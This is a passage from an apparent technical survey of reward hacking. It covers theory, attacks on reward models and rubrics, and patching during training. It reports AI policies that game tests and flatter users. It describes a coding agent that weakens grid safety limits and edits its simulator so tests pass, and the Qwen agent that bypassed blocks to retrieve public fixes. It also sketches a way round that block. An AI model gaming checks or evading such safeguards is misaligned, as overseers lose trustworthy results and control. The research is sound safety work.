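| Weight on the evaluation | Effort on coverage | Effort on accuracy | True value, as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1% | 77% |

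Wang and Huang prove that the same thing happens with any number of qualities. If the grader leaves at least one of them unmeasured and the evaluation has any weight, the policy puts too little effort into those qualities and falls short of the best true value it could achieve. Similarly, the answers of the medical policy trained on rubrics became more complete but less accurate.

The result compares the policy with an ideal one, not with the policy before training. If training also quadrupled the policy's total effort from 1 unit to 4, accuracy would receive 20 percent of that, or 0.8 units, up from 0.5. Both qualities would improve even though the split had become worse. A large shift in effort can also do only modest damage. In this example, moving from 50–50 to 80–20 lowers the true value by only 5 percent.

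The most doubtful assumption is that λ stays fixed. Training against the reward could raise it, since the reward does nothing to sustain effort on unmeasured qualities. Other training could lower it by teaching the policy what its developer wants. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing the policy's behaviour with and without evaluation, but a policy that suspects it is being tested in both cases would appear to have a lower λ than it does. They also accept that qualities can overlap. Careful reasoning might improve both coverage and accuracy, which would weaken the effect without removing it.

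They also claim that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever the reward undervalues it, but this doesn't follow from the model. If the reward valued coverage at 0.9 instead of 1, coverage would still get 78 percent of the effort, because accuracy counts for even less.

### More tools and fewer checks

Wang and Huang argue that the problem gets worse when a policy can use tools, such as a browser or a database. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that can interact. If all pairs interact, T tools create at least T + T(T − 1)/2 qualities. If the developer writes only two checks for every tool, there will be fewer checks than qualities once the policy has more than three tools.

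| Tools | Qualities | Checks | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| 10 | 55 | 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 1,275 | 100 | 8% |

Coverage falls towards zero whenever the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang think this is the normal case, because adding a tool takes little work but checking it against all the existing ones takes a lot. The gaps between visible and hidden tests in SpecBench suggest that interactions are easy to miss.

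The conclusion assumes that checking each quality takes some minimum effort. AI systems that write tests could greatly reduce that effort, and a test of the finished work can cover many interactions at once. Wang and Huang answer that a judge of the whole task gives the policy only one number, and so only one dimension of feedback.

This answer would wrongly count the true objective as exploitable. In the proof's model, that objective is itself a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and training on it would cause no distortion. Distortion depends on whether a fault lowers the score, not on how many scores there are. A judge of the whole task can miss faults, but whether it does depends on the judge, and the proof doesn't settle that.

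Wang and Huang also conjecture that above some level of capability, a policy will put part of its effort into making its work harder to evaluate. They give only a partial argument for this.

### How much information a safe reward needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a reward must convey about the designer's wishes before a very capable policy can safely optimise it. They study *consequentialist* rewards, which score outcomes and ignore how the policy reached them. Such a reward lets a designer ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but it leaves the choice of method to the policy.

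In Marklund and colleagues' main example, a coding agent manages the software of an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would be unlikely to get such changes accepted, which is why they associate catastrophe with competent agents.

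A designer who had thought of this failure could rule it out. The difficulty is that there are too many possible failures to list. The theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true reward:

information ≥ D(threshold, baseline) / attainability

The terms have these meanings:

- The *threshold* is the average true value that the designer requires for safety.
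- The *baseline* is roughly what a very capable policy would achieve by optimising a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes. Formally, it is the average true value in that case plus half the standard deviation.
- *Attainability* is the chance that a capable policy can bring about one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the most attainable outcome.
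- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with a probability equal to the threshold and one with a probability equal to the baseline.

For a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01:

D = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits

If attainability is one in a million, the reward needs at least 2.3 million bits.

The formula divides by attainability because the reward must be written before anyone knows which outcomes are possible. The policy effectively goes down the proxy's ranking until it reaches an outcome it can bring about. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the policy will typically pass over about a million of them first, so the reward must be reliable a long way down the ranking. D is the number of bits needed per outcome. Raising the chance of picking a good outcome from 1 to 50 percent takes about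 2.33 bits.

That total is about 290 kilobytes, the size of a short novel in plain text. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so supplying it through human comparisons alone would take at least 2.3 million of them, about 35 times as many pairs as DeepSeek-AI used to train its helpfulness judge. Collecting that many would be expensive but possible.

The argument therefore depends on attainability being much lower than one in a million. At one in a trillion, the minimum is 2.3 trillion bits, or about 290 gigabytes. Lowering the baseline to 0.001 has less effect, raising the original figure only to about 4 million bits. Marklund and colleagues expect enormous totals in practice because they count a system's entire future record as one outcome. Describing a single record could take terabytes, and any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable.

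### Do similar outcomes share a value?

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. This assumption is clearly false for two outcomes that differ by one line in a log file. People can also rule out a vast number of outcomes with a short instruction, such as "do not disable safety equipment".

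Marklund and colleagues partly answer this by grouping outcomes into clusters. True reward is the same for every outcome in a cluster and independent between clusters. The formula still holds, but attainability now means the chance of reaching any outcome in a cluster. They argue that this new definition may change little, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

The result is very sensitive to that last step. Suppose a cluster contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being possible. If they are all possible or all impossible together, the cluster's attainability is still one in a million and the minimum is still 2.3 million bits. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is possible is 63 percent, and the minimum falls to about 3.7 bits when this is the most attainable cluster.

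Real outcomes presumably lie between these extremes, and nobody has measured where. The theorem gives a good reason to doubt that a designer can list every failure in advance, but it doesn't show that a safe reward for a real task needs an impractical amount of information. A reward that contains the minimum amount of information can still be unsafe, because that information could be about the wrong outcomes.

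### Why limited optimisation can help

The information theorem applies to a policy that optimises the proxy as far as possible. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a proxy with very little information can be useful if the policy optimises it less. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

In an invented example, a policy starts by choosing at random from 1,000 plans, of which 100 are good, 899 are ordinary and one is an exploit.

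| Plan | True value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit | −1 | 2 |

Optimisation with pressure k multiplies each plan's probability by e^(k × proxy reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This gives exactly the policy that maximises the proxy reward with a Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A higher k means a weaker penalty.

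| Pressure k | Chance of the exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 12.2% | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 31.9% | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 58.3% | 1.56 | −0.19 |

At first, most of the probability moves from ordinary plans to good ones, because there are 100 good plans and only one exploit. Under further pressure, probability shifts to the exploit, which eventually has most of it. The true value rises and then falls, as it did in the overoptimisation experiments with learned judges.

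The theorem requires only that some of the policies the designer might start from are better than others. Then, with any amount of information, however small, optimizing some proxy at some level of pressure beats the best policy chosen without information. But the gain could be tiny, and the theorem doesn't locate the peak. Stopping early also gives up a lot, since always choosing a good plan would be worth 1 in the example. Marklund and colleagues suggest learning the designer's preferences during training to avoid this loss.

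### A penalty for leaving ordinary behaviour

The proxy in the example would look excellent before training, because it has a correlation of 0.95 with the true value across the plans that the starting policy chooses. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on a starting policy's ordinary behaviour, as this one does. They say that reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the starting policy.

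*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than the one Skalse and colleagues use. In the example with outcomes A, B and C, full optimisation leads to A, so the proxy is hackable under the stricter definition but can't cause hacking under this one.

Laidlaw and colleagues use the correlation, r, to prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

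true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The gains are relative to the starting policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the starting policy's. It is the ratio of each behaviour's new probability to its old probability, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

At k = 3 in the example, the proxy gain is 2.45 standard deviations and χ² is 17.6. The term to subtract is 1.29, which leaves a guaranteed gain of 1.21 standard deviations, or 0.37 in true value.

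| Pressure k | χ² | Guaranteed change in true value | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | +0.27 | +0.31 |
| 3 | 17.6 | +0.37 | +0.39 |
| 4 | 104 | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| 5 | 341 | −0.29 | −0.29 |

A designer who knew the correlation could choose the pressure with the highest guaranteed change and stop very near the true peak. The two are this close because the example has only three kinds of plan. In a richer problem the guarantee could be far too pessimistic, because it has to hold even for the worst true reward with the same correlation.

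Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train directly against that worst case and derive a stronger limit:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

In the example, this formula gives the actual change exactly. Across five test environments, their method had better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues.

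### What the penalty needs to know

Both formulas require the designer to know r, and estimating it from ordinary behaviour can give a badly wrong value. If the designer samples 100 plans from the starting policy in the example, there is a 90 percent chance that none of them is the exploit. In that case, the proxy and the true value agree on every plan in the sample, so the estimated correlation is 1. The recommended penalty is proportional to √(1 − r²), so it would be zero, and the designer would remove the protection against the exploit that the sample missed.

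Both guarantees also require that the new policy avoid anything the starting policy never does, because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the correlation doesn't limit how bad such behaviour could be. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so this condition usually holds formally, but the penalty can then become very large. If training raised one string's probability from one in a billion to one half, √χ² would be about 16,000, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which developers normally use, would be about 10.

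Such a steep penalty would prevent almost any exploit that the starting policy rarely produces, but it would also prevent excellent solutions that are just as rare, because the formula doesn't distinguish between them. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the method can avoid hacking, but they can't guarantee that it improves on the starting policy.

They tested it in several of Pan and colleagues' simulations, including the traffic one where the policy learned to park on the slip road. Their penalty compares how often two policies reach each combination of situation and action, whereas the usual penalty compares the actions they choose in the same situation. In the insulin simulation, giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two comparisons are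 the same.

The table shows the true reward, where numbers closer to zero are better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, usual penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
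| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The new penalty prevented the collapse in all three simulations. In the traffic and insulin simulations, it also achieved about 85 percent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, it achieved only 11 percent, possibly because good policies there differ more from the starting policy.

These figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers found by looking at the true reward. A designer would need gold labels to do the same. The choice of penalty mattered much less in a further test with a language model and a learned judge, where the true score was 16.94 with the χ² penalty, 16.81 with the usual penalty and 16.37 for the starting policy.

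### A wider range of behaviour weakens the guarantees

The guarantees in these results weaken as the range of possible policies grows. A proxy that is safe for a short list of policies can fail once mixtures of those policies are allowed. More tools create more qualities for the grader to miss. A little information about the designer's wishes is useful while the policy stays near its starting point, and the guarantee for a correlated proxy eventually disappears as training moves the policy away from that point. A designer can therefore gain safety by restricting the policy, but the same restriction may rule out the improvements that training was meant to find.

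None of the results predicts how much harm a particular flaw will do. Suppose the exploit among the 1,000 plans had a true value of 0.5 instead of −1. The proxy would be the same and still hackable, and training would change the policy in the same way. Yet at k = 5 the average true value would be 0.68 instead of −0.19. The formula for correlated proxies gives different guarantees in the two cases, but someone must first measure the exploit's true value to calculate the correlation.

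Much of the theory also measures performance against the best possible policy, a comparison that doesn't distinguish a disappointing result from a disastrous one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) proposes a scale with two other reference points. One is the value people would have if nobody deployed the AI system. The other is the value of a course of events unrelated to what they want, such as a carefully built city in Minecraft turning into random blocks.

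In a simple grid example, the first value is about 7.8 and the second is 0, so a policy that achieves 3.9 has undone half the benefit. A robot that knocks over a vase would score only slightly lower on this scale. Researchers can use the scale to grade the harm once they know how a policy performs, but they still have to find out what the policy does with the flaw.

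## Can flaws be found before training by attacking the reward?

A designer who can't prove that a reward is safe can still look for its flaws before training begins. *Adversarial evaluation* searches for flaws on purpose, in a loop:

1. Choose a grader to attack.
2. Search for outputs that it scores highly.
3. Use a second source to confirm that these outputs are bad.
4. Repair the grader and attack it again.

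In the median example, the designer could ask a colleague to earn three passes without computing a median. The colleague would probably notice that the test file is editable, even though none of the hundred sampled answers had touched it. A search like this can add to the list of patterns that an exposure audit measures.

The idea goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which proposed a reward that actively searches for ways it is being exploited. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes the proposal as a search for samples on which the reward model and human annotators disagree. Amodei and colleagues did not build it, and having people label every suspicious sample would have been expensive.

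### Training a policy to attack

Bukharin and colleagues replaced the human annotators with a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that the target scores highly and the second model scores very low. After rescaling both models' scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the attacker's reward is:

attack reward = target's score − λ × second model's score

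The weight λ was between 8 and 12. The formula applies only if the target scores the answer above its average for the starting model's answers to the same prompt. Any other answer gets a much lower reward. With λ = 10, some invented answers would earn:

| Answer | Target's score | Second model's score | Attack reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 | −9 |
| Good, but overrated by the target | 3 | 1.5 | −12 |
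| Bad, fools only the target | 1 | −2 | +21 |
| Bad, fools both | 3 | 3 | −27 |

The large weight stops the attacker from settling on good answers that the two models merely score differently. In a simulated test, giving the two models equal weight cut the success rate from 93 to 16 percent. Removing the threshold cut it to zero, presumably because the attacker then wrote text that both models scored low. The method's drawback, shown in the last row, is that training steers the attacker away from any flaw the two models share, because a bad answer that both score highly gets the lowest reward.

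Disagreement between reward models is a useful sign of a bad answer only when it is extreme. It had almost no correlation with quality across the starting model's ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 across the attacker's answers. Bukharin and colleagues therefore kept only attacks that produced far more disagreement than ordinary answers do.

They attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a popular accuracy benchmark. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the attacker's answer to another answer but human annotators preferred the other one. For comparison, they trained an ordinary policy for three times the training length that gave the best results.

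| Target | Attacker's success | Overtrained policy's success | Example of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | Rewards repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | Rewards gibberish inside a long answer |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | Rewards missing punctuation |

The attacker had only 8 billion parameters, so a small model given the right objective can defeat a much larger judge. Its attacks rarely worked on reward models other than the one they targeted.

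The overtrained policy mostly wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. An attacker's high success rate therefore shows that flaws exist, but not that ordinary training would reach them. In two of the eight runs by Wang and colleagues, for example, the policy never exploited the planted bias. A designer who repairs every flaw an attacker finds will spend some effort on flaws that would never have mattered.

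### Repairing the reward model

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its training data. Each pair had an above-average ordinary answer marked as preferred and an attack marked as rejected, so no new human labels were needed. They then retrained the reward model from scratch, and after two rounds the attacks no longer succeeded.

The repair was tested on reward models with 8 billion parameters, but not on the three leading reward models. Policies trained against a repaired reward model stayed better than the model they started from for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. In the simulated test, their best quality during training was only slightly higher. The repair therefore mainly gives the designer more room for error in choosing when to stop training.

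The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, about three times the 224 needed for ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the trained policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks were too similar to one another, so the reward model overfit to them.

### A hacker and an auditor

Comparing two reward models won't reveal a flaw they share. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look inside a single reward model instead. A language model called the Hacker learns to write answers that score highly and escape detection. A small network called the Auditor learns to estimate the probability that an answer is genuine. The Auditor reads the numbers the reward model computes just before reducing them to one score.

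The Auditor needs examples of exploits to learn from, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good. Beigi and colleagues select the suspicious ones with a formula:

suspicion = (1 − alignment) × excess reward

Excess reward is the score of the Hacker's answer minus the score of the answer people preferred, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. Alignment measures whether, inside the reward model, the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer does. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's answer 4, the excess reward is 2. The suspicion is then 0.2 if alignment is 0.9, and 1.8 if alignment is 0.1.

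Once trained, the Auditor reduces the rewards of suspicious answers while a new policy trains:

reduced reward = reward × (probability that the answer is genuine)^γ

In a test on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, the reward model's average scores were almost the same, at 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits. The Auditor's average probabilities were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer with a probability of 0.89 keeps 79 percent of its reward, and one with a probability of 0.21 keeps 4 percent. GPT-4, which read only the text, separated the groups less well, with averages of 0.78 and 0.34.

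Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of hacking: giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees (sycophancy), padding answers, and gaming the tests in programming tasks. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Training | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Test gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
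| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Ordinary reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The Auditor did this with little loss of helpfulness, which was 78.6 compared with 79.2 for the ordinary reward model. The policy also solved slightly more programming problems on the first attempt.

The fourth row helps explain where the gain comes from. Retraining on the Hacker's answers beat Adv-RM, which suggests that the Hacker found more relevant exploits, but the Auditor improved results more. Beigi and colleagues argue that a policy can eventually get around a one-time repair, while the Auditor checks every answer throughout training. However, the Auditor stops learning before that training starts, so it is a fixed defence too. Its advantage may come from having much more information than a single score.

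Both attack and defence carried over between kinds of hacking. Training a Hacker only to game tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, and training one on sycophancy raised its rate of test gaming from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. An Auditor trained on sycophancy cut average length from 347 to 178 tokens, close to the 162 tokens reached by an Auditor trained on length. It helped much less with programming, where it lowered test gaming only from 61.3 to 48.2 percent, while an Auditor trained on test gaming lowered it to 19.6 percent.

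The method requires access to the reward model's internals, and it can miss flaws that come from the preference data. If the people who compared answers had preferred flattery, the direction from rejected to preferred answers would point towards flattery, and the method could mistake a flattering exploit for a genuine improvement.

### Tempting answers to impossible tasks

An attacker can read a rubric's criteria, but someone still has to decide whether a high-scoring answer is bad. Qin and colleagues made this easier by building 169 tasks that can't honestly be given a definite answer. Each task consists of a fixed set of documents and a request for a conclusion they don't support. A separate certificate lists what an honest answer must acknowledge and which claims it may not make.

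One task requires the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, given as a single percentage with no hedging. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and give no such figure. A language model wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", treating missing evidence as evidence of no effect. An attacker who followed the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

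In the full benchmark, a model writes a rubric without seeing the certificate. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an attack, which is an answer designed to score well, and a smaller Claude model grades it alongside an honest answer. The rubric counts as exploited if the attack scores at least as high as the honest answer and Opus 5, now acting as verifier, finds that the attack violates the certificate.

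Across 150 tasks, the share of each model's rubrics that attackers exploited ranged from 8 percent for Opus 5 to 26 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the range was 36 to 98 percent. Attackers never exploited the rubrics written directly from the certificates for those 45 tasks, so it was possible to write rubrics that withstood at least these attackers.

A generic rubric that asked for a decisive, well-cited answer was exploited on 64 percent of the hard tasks, and seven of the eleven models did no better. Qin and colleagues suggest that detailed criteria can guide the attacker. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the exploitation rate for all three models tested, but only to between 22 and 49 percent.

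These rates come from a deliberate attack. In a smaller test, a model that never saw the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks, and the rubric was used to pick the best one. On the 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the chosen answer was always honest. But picking the best of five applies far less optimisation pressure than a training run, so this result is only weak evidence of what would happen after thousands of training steps.

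### Repairing a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use attacks to improve rubrics. In one example, a rubric for a question about France checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

RubricArmor attacks and repairs each question's rubric in up to seven rounds. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect. A grader confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a quality judge confirms the defect. A repair agent then rewrites the rubric. The system accepts the change only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the valid criteria are intact.

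The researchers measured how often each rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score, averaged over nine sets of pairs.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written directly by the model | 70.1% |
| Model describes possible defects but writes no bad answer | 71.7% |
| Model writes full-mark answers without trying to make them bad | 72.8% |
| Best competing method | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

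The middle rows suggest that the attack has to be concrete and deliberately bad. Asking a model to criticise its own rubric achieved little, perhaps because some of the defects it described were not real. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer. On one benchmark, the average rose from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small Qwen policies on rubrics for 2,000 questions. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric methods. Its lead held when the evaluation corrected for length and style, so padding is an unlikely explanation. This is only indirect evidence that the repairs reduced hacking, because the researchers did not measure how often the policies exploited the rubrics.

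### What a benchmark score predicts

Attacks take a lot of resources, so designers would like to judge a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of answer pairs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 113 reward models, benchmark accuracy correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers each model picked from a group of 16.

The benchmark was much less useful for reinforcement learning. In training runs with 17 reward models, low scores somewhat predicted poor results, but suitable models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they had a different starting model from the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training results.

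This makes sense because training moves the policy much further from its starting point than picking the best of 16 answers does. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark can be misleading when the benchmark's answers differ substantially from the policy's own.

Other studies found similar results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive link between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), rankings on three benchmarks of personal preferences correlated at just 0.03 to 0.37 with rankings after reinforcement learning. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it held up during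 training, and that random errors did less harm than systematic ones.

For example, Adv-RM's repair raised the reward model's score on the original RewardBench only from 83.3 to 84.0, although training then stayed stable for two to three times as long. A benchmark made of hacked answers may be more informative. In *HARVE* (2026), eight open reward models scored the sound answer above a hacked one in 68 to 84 percent of pairs, but each had at least one weak category, and larger models were not consistently better. But a fixed benchmark covers only the hacks its designers thought of.

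### A failed attack and a successful exploit

The case for attacking a reward before training depends on the attacker finding the flaws that a policy would later exploit. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this directly, on a small scale, in *Reward Under Attack*. They studied *process reward models*, which score each step of a mathematical solution. Their attack used full access to the reward model's internals to find up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. Separately, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy using only the reward model's scores.

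| Reward model | Score of wrong solutions | Score after adding 100 tokens | Reward in training | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 0.31 | 0.92 | Above 0.8 | At most about 4% |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0% |

The attack exposed the flaw in the Skywork model but missed the one in the Qwen model. Qwen scores a solution by its worst step, and adding text does not remove a wrong step that is already there. But the policy could write anything, and it learned to output only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence has no mathematics in it, so it has no wrong step.

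The attacker therefore knew more than the policy but had less freedom. A longer search might not have helped. Lengthening the attack on Skywork from 1 token to 50 and then 100 raised the score from 0.34 to 0.53 and then 0.92, but against Qwen even 100 tokens achieved nothing. A designer who also tried known tricks might have done better, since the winning sentence resembles "Thought process:", which had already fooled other judges.

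Two reward models are too few to estimate how often attacks give false reassurance. The warning about Skywork was correct, but the attack found a different exploit from the one the policy learned. The attack found strings of connecting words and formatting, while the policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased those solutions without changing the mathematics, 43 percent of the gain in reward disappeared.

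### Stronger attackers and better verifiers

A designer can give the attacker advantages that the policy won't have. The attacker can read the rubric or the grader's internals, use more computing power, and concentrate entirely on fooling the grader. Adv-RM suggests that this concentration helps, because its attacker succeeded far more often than an overtrained policy that started from the same model. But the results for Qwen show that these advantages don't help if the attacker searches in the wrong place.

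A better attacker also doesn't settle which answers are bad. Qin and colleagues tested the attacker and the verifier separately on the 45 hard tasks, using the rubrics written by Opus 5. When they replaced Opus 5 with GPT-5.5 as the attacker, the number of exploited rubrics only fell from 16 to 15. They then changed only the verifier, keeping GPT-5.5's answers and the scores those answers had received.

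| Verifier | Rubrics counted as exploited |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 (33%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 45 (67%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 45 (76%) |

The three verifiers' results differed by more than a factor of two, even though all had the same certificates. Nobody knows which is most accurate. An audit found that some of the benchmark's own honest answers left out points the certificates required. Most graders have no certificate. In RubricArmor's main experiments, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite served as the attacker, the quality judge, the repair agent and the reviewer, so a mistake it can't detect could pass every check except the grader's. Designers will leave flaws in place if their verifier is too lenient and penalise good answers if it is too strict.

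The experiments also leave out the hardest case, where the later policy is much more capable than the attacker. In Adv-RM and in the work by Beigi and colleagues, the attacker and the policy started from the same or similar models. In RubricArmor, the attacker was more capable than the small policies trained afterwards. A developer training the most capable model yet has no stronger model to attack the reward with. The developer would have to use a weaker attacker with more time and more knowledge of the grader, and none of these experiments measured how far those advantages can compensate for lower capability.

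## Can repairs keep pace with a policy that keeps improving?

Attacking a reward before training finds only the flaws the attacker can reach, so developers also repair rewards during training. They monitor the policy's behaviour, change the reward when the policy exploits it, and continue training. How long this can work depends on what the policy does after an exploit stops working and on how quickly anyone notices the next one.

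### The nearest strategy still allowed

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that patching is likely to fail because a system blocked from one bad strategy tends to adopt a similar one. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the AI alignment wiki Arbital, explains why. Suppose the highest-scoring plan is bad and the programmers penalise it. Whatever made that plan score well probably makes similar plans score well too, so the new highest-scoring plan is likely to be the most similar one that the penalty doesn't cover.

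In the wiki's example, programmers tell an AI system to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. When it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it switches to cocaine. When they penalise every listed drug, it starts work on an unlisted one. When they forbid it to administer drugs at all, it plans to pay humans to do so. After each patch, the system behaves well until it becomes capable of finding the next option.

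Patching one exploit changes little when the policy can find others that score almost as well. Suppose honest work scores 0.6 and the policy can find ten exploits, which score 1.00, 0.98, 0.96 and so on down to 0.82. Patching the best exploit lowers the policy's highest available score by only 0.02. Honest work becomes the best strategy only after the tenth patch, and by then a stronger policy may have found an eleventh exploit.

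Arbital lists three conditions for the argument. The system must be searching for whatever achieves its goal, there must be too many options for anyone to describe all the relevant ones, and the designer must be unable to define exactly what is good. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a designer who bans the centre square can check all the others. Chess fails the third, because the rules define a win exactly.

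A developer who adds a penalty to a flawed reward is roughly building a system to maximise something "except for" a list of bad cases. A commenter on the page objected that nobody sensible would do this, since it is obviously doomed. It is more useful to ask how many similar exploits a particular flaw allows. For example, there are many ways to download a known bug fix, but far fewer than there are ways to make people happy.

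### When developers blocked the way to the fix

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a fairly direct test, in which the Qwen Team trained a coding agent on real bugs whose fixes were already public. To keep the agent from looking up the fixes, the team took the usual precautions, including removing the project's branches, tags and link to its online copy. Later in training, the agent found other ways to reach them, by reconnecting the project to GitHub, making a fresh copy of the whole project, or downloading the history with a general-purpose tool.

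The agent needed the network to install software and read documentation, so the team blocked only commands that contained both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget", and told the agent that the action was prohibited. After inspecting sessions by hand, the team concluded that the hacking had been "effectively eliminated". With the block in place, the agent's average session grew from 50 to 130 turns during training, which the team interprets as a new ability to work on longer tasks.

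The first part of this case fits Yudkowsky's argument very well, but the ending doesn't, because one broader rule apparently closed off all the neighbouring routes the agent was using. That result rests on manual inspection rather than a measured rate, however, and the rule is easy to get around in principle. A Python script that assembled the web address from two pieces would contain neither a complete link nor any of the blocked words. The same team later found that another of its models retrieved existing solutions in about 4 percent of runs, despite similar precautions.

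*AuraForge* (2026), which trains coding agents to write secure software, reports a similar failure and a more drastic repair. Its developers first hid the commits that contained the reference solution. Agents kept exploiting the rest of the history, because a feature usually develops over many commits by different people. The developers then deleted the history and supplied each project as a single commit. This resembles Arbital's recommendation to specify what a system may do instead of listing what it may not.

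Blocking an exploit throughout training can also prevent the policy from becoming good at it. *SWE-Master* (2026) intercepted attempts to retrieve fixes and returned a warning, both when training on examples and during reinforcement learning. When the researchers later lifted the restriction in a test, the model did slightly worse. They think it had never learned to use the shortcut effectively, so its attempts to cheat were less successful than ordinary work. The test did not include further training with the shortcut available, which might have taught the model to use it.

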